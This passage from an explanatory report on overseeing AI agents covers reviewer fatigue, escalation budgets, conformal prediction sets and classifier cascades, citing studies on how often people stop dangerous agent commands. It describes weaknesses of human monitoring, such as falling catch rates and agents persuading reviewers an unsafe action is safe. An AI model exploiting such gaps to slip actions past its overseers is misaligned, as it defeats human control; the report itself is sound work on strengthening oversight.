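Sending more cases to a human reviewer can reduce the number of unsafe actions the reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 cases, of which ten are unsafe, and catches 80 percent of the unsafe ones, or eight. The overseer then adds 50 cases, one of them unsafe. If the longer queue lowers the catch rate to 70 percent, the reviewer catches an average of 7.7 of the 11 unsafe cases.

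*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that accounts for reviewer fatigue. It decides who gets each case based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already reviewed. In the simulations, a person's accuracy rose briefly as they warmed up and then fell along an S-shaped curve. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, FALCON's accuracy averaged over all possible divisions of labour was 74.0 percent, compared with 71.0 percent for the best alternative. In a separate comparison on the same photographs, FALCON led by about 4 points when people tired quickly and 2.5 when they hardly tired. The simulated people never recovered during a session, and every case tired them equally.

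*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies the idea to coding agents. Turan labelled 125 proposed actions, most of them deliberately difficult, as safe, needing approval, or to be blocked. Three language models simulating reviewers labelled them too, one instructed to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these models did.

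Turan then modelled a reviewer who catches every unsafe action up to a capacity of C reviews. Each review beyond C lowers the catch rate by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20 percent. The software can allow an action or escalate it, but can't block it.

| Reviews before fatigue sets in (C) | Best escalation rate | Unsafe actions let through at that rate | Let through if everything goes to the reviewer |
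|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, safety is highest when some cases are not escalated. This result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan acknowledges assuming rather than measuring. If the reviewer never tired, escalating every case would be safest.

The best rates are also no guide for a real agent, because they are close to the share of unsafe actions in this set. Counting those that needed approval, 83 of the 125 actions (66 percent) were unsafe. Even if the software escalated exactly those 83, about 37 percent of them would still get through at C = 25, because the modelled reviewer is overloaded long before the end.

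### Measured evidence on reviewer load

Some studies have measured real people, mostly in medicine. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readers whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies that looked at alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff learned to ignore frequent false alarms, and in some hospitals they switched the alarms off.

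The evidence closest to AI oversight comes from coding agents that ask permission before they act. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests probably concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention.

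According to the website Hyrax, Anthropic tested how often people stop dangerous commands. People stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6 percent), while the classifier that now replaces many of the requests for human approval stopped 89 percent. People stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic makes the product that does better in these figures. A full comparison would also need both false alarm rates. The drop within sessions may partly reflect differences between the people or commands in long and short sessions. But the low starting level is at least as striking as the drop. A fresh reviewer in Turan's model catches everything, while these people missed more than four in five dangerous commands from the start. The cost rule's limit rises from 2 to about 12 percent at a catch rate of 17 percent, and to 40 percent at a catch rate of 5 percent.

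Hyrax reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans an agent proposes. They may often reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous, but the figure suggests that people read plans more carefully than single commands. Reviewers may do better when asked once about a whole plan than when asked 30 times about its steps.

The remedy depends on why attention drops. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible mechanisms: too much demanding work and repeated exposure to the same alert. Giving each reviewer fewer cases addresses the first, but grouping identical alerts into one decision may help more with the second.

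### Stages between the first model and the person

A stronger model can often settle a case without a human reviewer, as in the judge cascades described earlier, but each stage that clears cases adds its own errors. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how to divide a limit on total errors among the stages in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*.

Each stage's error can be measured as the share of all cases that the stage accepts and gets wrong. Only one stage can accept a given case, so these shares, unlike selective risks, add up to the share for the whole system.

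The overseer splits the total budget α into a budget αₖ for each stage k, fixes all the thresholds, and tests each stage on fresh labelled cases. If a stage accepts m wrong answers in a test of n cases, it passes when

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ αₖ.

The cascade goes into use only if every stage passes. The expected share of accepted errors is then at most α, averaged over possible test sets. Splitting the budget across stages requires more labels. A single test with a 2 percent budget needs at least 49 cases, while two stages with 1 percent each need at least 99 cases per test.

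When dangers are rare, the test cases should all be unsafe ones, because a limit on the error rate across all cases can be met even when many unsafe cases are missed. Coverage measured across all cases has the same problem. The shares of unsafe cases cleared at each stage also add up across stages.

The guarantee doesn't cover cases that no stage accepts. For these, Sun and colleagues use the most confident answer already generated and count any error as zero. If an overseer sends these cases to a person instead, the person's mistakes also go uncounted. For the guarantee to cover the final decision, the overseer has to treat the person as the last stage, with a budget and a test like the others.

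Sun and colleagues report their main results at a total error budget of 45 percent, which is far too loose for oversight. Their cascade of three small models passed on all three sets of questions, but the middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate on every set. On school mathematics, it was right 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.3 percent for the cascade. The separate tests of each stage did show where a cascade fails. With a 25 percent budget on the same problems, the cascade failed because its last stage made one more error than its own budget allowed, even though the estimated total error was only 18 percent.

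The cases that reach a person through such stages can be ones the models are confident about. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a system for medical safety questions in which language models play nurses, doctors and specialists on three tiers. Each model assigns a risk level, gives its confidence in that assessment, and decides whether to escalate. Requests for human review tended to come with higher confidence, and those with confidence above 0.90 were mostly for cases the system rated high or critical risk.

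Kim and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but the models' prompt listed both high risk and uncertainty as reasons to escalate. It also fits the cost rule, because higher stakes make a review more valuable at any level of confidence. When a classifier confidently labels a case unsafe, the prediction set is {unsafe}, so a person would never see the case under a policy of escalating only two-label sets. Software can block such a case without review if doing nothing is harmless, but in medical triage doing nothing is often harmful, because delay can also kill.

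Removing the first tier's models reduced safety more than removing those of any other tier, and putting the strongest models there worked about as well as using them in every tier. In a small study with six doctors and 20 triage cases, the doctors agreed moderately on whether human review had been necessary but hardly agreed on whether the system's final recommendation was appropriate. A single doctor's verdict would therefore have been a weak standard for judging the recommendation.

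### A workable policy

An overseer can rank cases by the harm a review is expected to prevent, which is the chance that the case is unsafe, times the harm a miss would cause, times the chance that the reviewer catches it. The examples below are invented, and their prediction sets assume accurate probabilities and a threshold of 0.70.

| Case | Chance it is unsafe | Cost of a miss | Catch rate | Expected saving | Prediction set |
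|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine file edit | 1% | 50 | 80% | 0.4 | {safe} |
| Installing an unfamiliar package | 10% | 50 | 80% | 4 | {safe} |
| Deleting a backup | 1% | 5,000 | 80% | 40 | {safe} |
| Lock-picking advice that divides moderators | 50% | 5 | 50% | 1.25 | {safe, unsafe} |

If each review counts as a loss of 1, every case except the file edit is worth reviewing. If reviewers have time for only two cases, they should see the deletion and the installation. Escalating cases with two-label prediction sets would send them only the lock-picking advice.

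In daily use, the ranking needs some rules around it.

1. **Measure the reviewers.** The overseer mixes known unsafe cases into the queue to estimate the catch rate and how it changes over a session. The limit on reviews per person should come from these tests.
2. **Reserve some time.** If five people can each do 80 careful reviews a day, the overseer might keep 40 of the 400 for random audits and 60 for sudden changes in traffic. The other 300 go to the top of the ranking.
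3. **Send the highest stakes straight to a person.** For an action that could cost 5,000, the difference between a 0.1 and a 1 percent risk decides how urgent a review is, and few overseers have enough labels to tell these apart. Other cases can go to a stronger model first, if tests show that it settles them reliably.
4. **Find out why a case is unclear.** If moderators are split on lock-picking, one more opinion settles little. The people who write the policy should decide the question once, after which the overseer relabels the affected calibration cases. If the classifier lacks knowledge, as with the Welsh recipe, the case should go to someone who has it.
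5. **Distrust old probabilities after a drift alarm.** The reserved reviews go to unfamiliar traffic, chosen partly at random so that the labels can be used for recalibration. Until those labels arrive, high-stakes actions of the new kind should wait for a person.
6. **Decide in advance what happens to the overflow.** Some cases will deserve a review and not get one. Holding them suits actions that nobody can undo, while reversible ones can go ahead and be checked later. If the held cases pile up every day, the agents are doing more than the overseer can supervise.

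The catch rate can change the ranking more than any threshold can. If reviewers catch only 5 percent of unsafe actions, as Anthropic's testers reportedly did late in a session, reviewing the package installation saves 0.25 and is no longer worth the time. Reviewing the deletion still saves 2.5, but reviewers would miss 95 percent of dangerous deletions. The overseer would then gain more from shortening sessions or displaying each case better than from sending reviewers more cases.

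## Do people decide better when they see a prediction set?

When a case reaches a reviewer, the software can display its prediction set, its probability, its best guess or nothing. A mathematical argument supports showing the set, but it applies to a particular kind of decision maker, and people don't always use sets as the theory assumes.

### Choosing the best worst case

A calibrated probability tells a decision maker how to minimise average loss, provided that they know nothing the classifier doesn't. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider someone who wants a floor under the outcome instead. Let a(x) be the action taken for case x, u the utility of an action given the true label, and ν(x) the floor. The requirement is

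P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

and the aim is to make the floor as high as possible on average. They prove that a suitable prediction set carries all the information this person needs. The best action is then the max-min choice, the one whose worst outcome over the labels in the set is least bad.

The table uses the losses from the previous section: 50 for letting an unsafe action through, 5 for blocking a safe one and 1 for a review by someone who is always right. Each cell gives the largest possible loss if the set contains the true label.

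| Action | {safe} | {unsafe} | {safe, unsafe} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Block | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Review | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-min choice | allow | block | review |

If a long review queue raises the loss from a review to 6, the choice for {safe, unsafe} changes to blocking. An empty set has no worst case, so the overseer needs a separate rule for it.

The first half of the proof is that, with 90 percent coverage, the loss stays within the table's limit in at least 90 percent of cases. The second half starts from any policy and floor that meet the requirement. In each case, the labels for which the policy's action reaches the floor form a prediction set. These sets have at least 90 percent coverage, and the max-min choice for each set guarantees a floor at least as high, so no policy can beat the best one based on prediction sets.

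The best prediction set depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Kiyani and colleagues show that thresholding a score doesn't always produce the best set, so an ordinary conformal set can guarantee a lower minimum utility than one designed for the decision.

The floor also does not limit losses in the remaining 10 percent of cases. The cost rule from the previous section can still call for review of an action with the set {safe} if the action is risky enough, but the max-min choice allows it however harmful a miss would be. An overseer who mainly fears a rare catastrophe therefore needs either a far lower α or the cost rule.

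### One set, several readings

In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that coverage is an average over many cases, while a reviewer has to decide a single case. Some applied papers describe the guarantee as "personalized", a mistake that people also make with confidence intervals. A set also doesn't show which of its labels is more likely.

Hullman and colleagues list several ways a person might use a prediction set. Suppose a reviewer reads a response, estimates a 30 percent chance that it is unsafe, and then sees a set with 90 percent coverage. The last row assumes that one in six {safe} sets has been wrong, the same rate as for one-label sets in the earlier example of 1,000 responses, and that 40 percent of responses with two-label sets have been unsafe.

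| How the reviewer uses the set | Chance of "unsafe" after seeing {safe} | Chance of "unsafe" after seeing {safe, unsafe} |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the 90 percent to this response | 10% | 30% |
| Treats the labels in the set as the only ones possible, and as equally likely | 0% | 50% |
| Relies on the record of such sets | 17% | 40% |

A reviewer who sees {safe} and applies the 90 percent coverage rate to this response will put the chance that it is unsafe at 10 percent, whatever they thought before. That estimate is right for someone who knows only the set, but this reviewer has also read the response. If they had recognised a plain threat in it, they would be ignoring that knowledge.

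Hullman and colleagues conclude that the best way to combine a prediction set with one's own knowledge is undefined, except for someone who wants the max-min choice. Calibrated probabilities have a milder version of this problem. If a classifier gives a request a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, but the reviewer knows that someone stole the user's account this morning, the 10 percent no longer applies. According to many studies comparing statistical predictions with expert judgement, the software alone will usually decide better if the reviewer has no extra information. Reviewers are most useful when they have information the classifier lacks, and the coverage guarantee doesn't account for that information.

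### Two experiments on labelling

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or types of named entity in sentences. Each task had 10 or 20 possible labels. One group had no help, one saw the model's three most likely labels, and one saw a conformal set. Both displays had the same coverage, which participants knew.

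People shown conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people shown three-label lists. On the emotion task, their accuracy was 59.1 percent, compared with 55.4 percent for people shown the lists. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels, and helped most when they contained a single label. They didn't consistently make people faster.

The trial had no group that saw only the model's best guess, effectively a one-label set. On two of the three tasks, that guess was right more often than the people with sets were. For emotions it was right 67.2 percent of the time, so participants would have done better by copying it. On the photographs, people beat the model overall, but for some kinds of object the model recognised poorly, people with sets did worse than people without help. An overseer should expect the same with types of unsafe prompt that the classifier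 tends to miss.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included the best guess as a comparison. Its 600 participants each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. Twelve of the photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added to create a distribution shift. The study had four conditions: no predictions, the best guess with its probability, the top ten labels with their probabilities, and a conformal set with a 95 percent coverage target.

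| Images | Best guess | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, unaltered, sets of about 8 labels | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Easy, altered | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, altered, sets of about 30 labels | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, altered, sets of about 91 labels | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Without help, people were right on 23.6 percent of the images in the third row and 52.2 percent of those in the last. Sets helped a good deal in one group of hard altered images and not at all in the other. In both groups, a poor best guess left people less accurate than no help did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions may be better for hard, shifted cases with very large sets. Each group of altered images had 20 or fewer pictures, so the figures could change with a different selection.

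The sets had an advantage on hard altered images because they contained the right label more often. They grew on these images and so still contained it for 90 percent of them, while the top ten contained it for 60 percent in the third row and 20 percent in the last.

### Should people have to choose from the set?

In both of those trials, people could ignore the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared a strict rule, which required people to pick a label from the set, with a lenient one that added the option "Other". The 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers about noisy images in 16 categories. On their own, people were right 76.0 percent of the time and the classifier 84.8 percent. The strict rule gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every competitive value of α.

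Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by counting two outcomes under the lenient rule. People gave the right answer when the set omitted it less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. But the second count overstates the harm from choosing outside the set, because it includes people who picked a wrong label from inside it, which the strict rule also allows.

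They also choose α by the accuracy people achieve with the sets, instead of fixing a coverage target. With 120 calibration images there are 120 possible thresholds, and testing each one separately would take many answers. Their method assumes that someone who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that contained it. Under this assumption, one answer gives the result for at least half of the remaining thresholds, so about seven answers cover all 120. Nobody can test the assumption directly, but on average people did better with smaller sets, except on the easiest images.

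With a safe/unsafe classifier, the strict rule lets the reviewer choose only when the set is {safe, unsafe} or empty, so it amounts to selective classification. If an attacker's prompt gets the set {safe}, the reviewer isn't allowed to call it unsafe. The rule improves average accuracy but removes the reviewer's check on confident mistakes.

### How far does labelling resemble oversight?

In these experiments, prediction sets shortened lists of 10 to 1,000 labels. A safe/unsafe verdict has only two labels, so {safe, unsafe} rules out neither, and {safe} is a best guess without its probability. The part of the benefit that comes from a shorter list can't apply to safe/unsafe verdicts.

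The benefit under distribution shift is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues' sets kept most of their coverage by growing to dozens of labels, which is impossible when there are only two labels, and Leong's safety classifiers lost much of their coverage on harmful prompts. The images also had agreed labels, all errors counted equally, and no image was designed to deceive the viewer, whereas an agent's explanation of its own action may well persuade a reviewer that the action is safe.

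Sorting unsafe prompts into risk categories is a closer match, because a reviewer can then use the set to find the right specialist. Rare categories make this difficult. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, point out that ordinary conformal sets can repeatedly leave out rare labels, while setting a separate threshold for each label can make the sets too long for a person to check.

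One of the compromises from Ding and colleagues divides each label's probability by how common the label is. Suppose a classifier gives a prompt a probability of 0.30 for harassment, which makes up 10 percent of prompts, and 0.02 for biological weapons, which make up 0.1 percent. The adjusted scores are 3 and 20, so the biological weapons label enters the set first. The method still guarantees overall coverage, but it doesn't guarantee coverage of each rare label. Ding and colleagues developed it for identifying plants and animals, and an overseer would have to check whether it makes reviewers' lists too long.

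### When the software says nothing

Simulations of selective classification usually assume that people decide an escalated case as they would without the AI system. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), by Bondi and colleagues, tested this assumption with data from wildlife conservation. The experiments varied whether people were told the AI system's prediction and whether they were told that it had deferred to them. What people were told significantly changed the accuracy of their judgements.

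A larger study with professionals, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), shows how the errors can change. In it, 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, working from written hospital cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination of them, and each condition had its own treatment. The clinicians decided the first three cases without AI. For the next six, 125 clinicians saw all of a model's predictions, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead them.

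On the conditions where the model's predictions were likely to mislead, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 percent of the time without AI and 50 percent when they saw the predictions. Hiding the predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message were significantly more likely to withhold needed treatments than clinicians without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice.

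They may have taken the lack of a prediction from the model as a sign that nothing was wrong. After the three cases without AI, each had ticked a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so a written explanation wasn't enough to prevent the effect. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could account for part of the change.

The abstentions were also unrealistically good. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, and only about 11 percent of the hidden predictions were right. A real classifier would still show some wrong predictions.

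If reviewers of AI systems react the same way, they will miss more unsafe actions after an abstention than they would without a monitor. The catch rate in the cost rule should therefore come from tests with the actual display, including its abstention message.

### Sets that are too wide

Max-min choices can go wrong when a task is so ambiguous that most sets contain most labels. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, tested this with software that writes replies to mathematics students. A small classifier predicted which teaching strategy a human tutor would use, and a language model wrote 32 candidate replies. A judge model scored how well each reply suited each strategy. One rule picked the reply with the highest average score, weighted by each strategy's probability. The max-min rule picked the reply with the highest minimum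 score across the strategies in a 95 percent prediction set.

The classifier was right 47.3 percent of the time, and the average set contained 77 percent of the possible strategies. A separate reward model gave ordinary replies an average score of 0.858. Averaging over strategies raised the score to 0.892, while the max-min rule lowered it to 0.809. More than half of the sets included poor strategies, such as giving a generic answer or simply telling the student the solution. These strategies had the lowest scores, so the max-min rule favored replies that suited them.

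The max-min rule usually helped when the same methods were used to choose between machine-written peer reviews, where the sets excluded more options. Models made and scored all of these choices, so the results show how the decision rule performs but give little evidence of how people would use the sets.

Suppose 80 percent of a safe/unsafe classifier's prediction sets contain both labels. With the costs in the table above, the max-min rule sends all of those cases to review, and it treats a response with a 31 percent chance of being unsafe the same as one with a 69 percent chance. An overseer with limited reviewers would need the probabilities to decide which to send first.

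### Several reviewers for one case

An overseer can also use a prediction set to choose which experts to rely on. The method in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) starts with each expert's first answer and a record of which labels that expert tends to confuse. It drops experts whose answer is outside the set. It then picks the label in the set that the remaining answers best support, and keeps the experts whose records suggest they would be right more than half the time when that label is true. These experts choose again from the set, and the method takes the majority answer.

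In simulations with recorded human labels for two sets of images, this method beat both random groups of experts and groups chosen to favour the majority's answer. The method treats the experts' errors as independent, and the proof that sets improve the bound on accuracy assumes α = 0, meaning that the sets never miss the true label.

The first step is the most worrying for safety decisions, because if the set for a dangerous prompt is {safe}, the method drops every reviewer who called the prompt unsafe. An overseer would do better to treat an experienced reviewer's disagreement with a one-label set as a reason for a second review.

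### What should a reviewer see?

None of the studies covered here tested a complete display for people who review AI behaviour, but the evidence suggests what to include and which misreadings to guard against. The invented example below shows a display for a response whose prediction set has two labels.

| Item | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Prediction set | The classifier could not rule out "safe" or "unsafe". |
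| Record of such sets | 160 of the last 400 responses with this set were unsafe. |
| Error rate and scope | Sets miss the correct label for about 10 percent of all responses. This rate does not apply to any single response. |
| Calibration data | 1,000 English-language responses from March |
| Drift | No alarm since March. Small changes may go unnoticed. |
| Cost of a miss | High: the action can't be undone. |

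The record is more useful than the coverage rate because it describes sets like the one on the screen. It has to come from cases that people labelled regardless of what the set contained, including random audits of one-label sets. The display can also show a recalibrated probability if the overseer has enough labels to trust it. It shouldn't call the response "ambiguous" unless the overseer has tested whether two-label sets indicate that people disagree.

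After a drift alarm, the software should hide the error rate and the record until new labels confirm them. It may be best to hide the set as well, since on hard altered images Zhang and colleagues' participants did no better with very large sets than without help. When the software abstains, it should give the reason, such as "this prompt is unlike the calibration data", and state that the abstention is not evidence of safety. Jabbour and colleagues' result suggests that some reviewers will still treat it as evidence of safety.

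For high-stakes cases, reviewers could record their own verdict before seeing the prediction set. This would preserve what they noticed themselves and let the overseer measure how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the set.

The overseer can also use the known unsafe cases in the queue to test a display, by randomly assigning which display each reviewer gets. The test needs about 300 decisions on unsafe cases for each display to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20 to 30 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. It needs more if each reviewer makes many decisions, because one person's errors tend to be similar.
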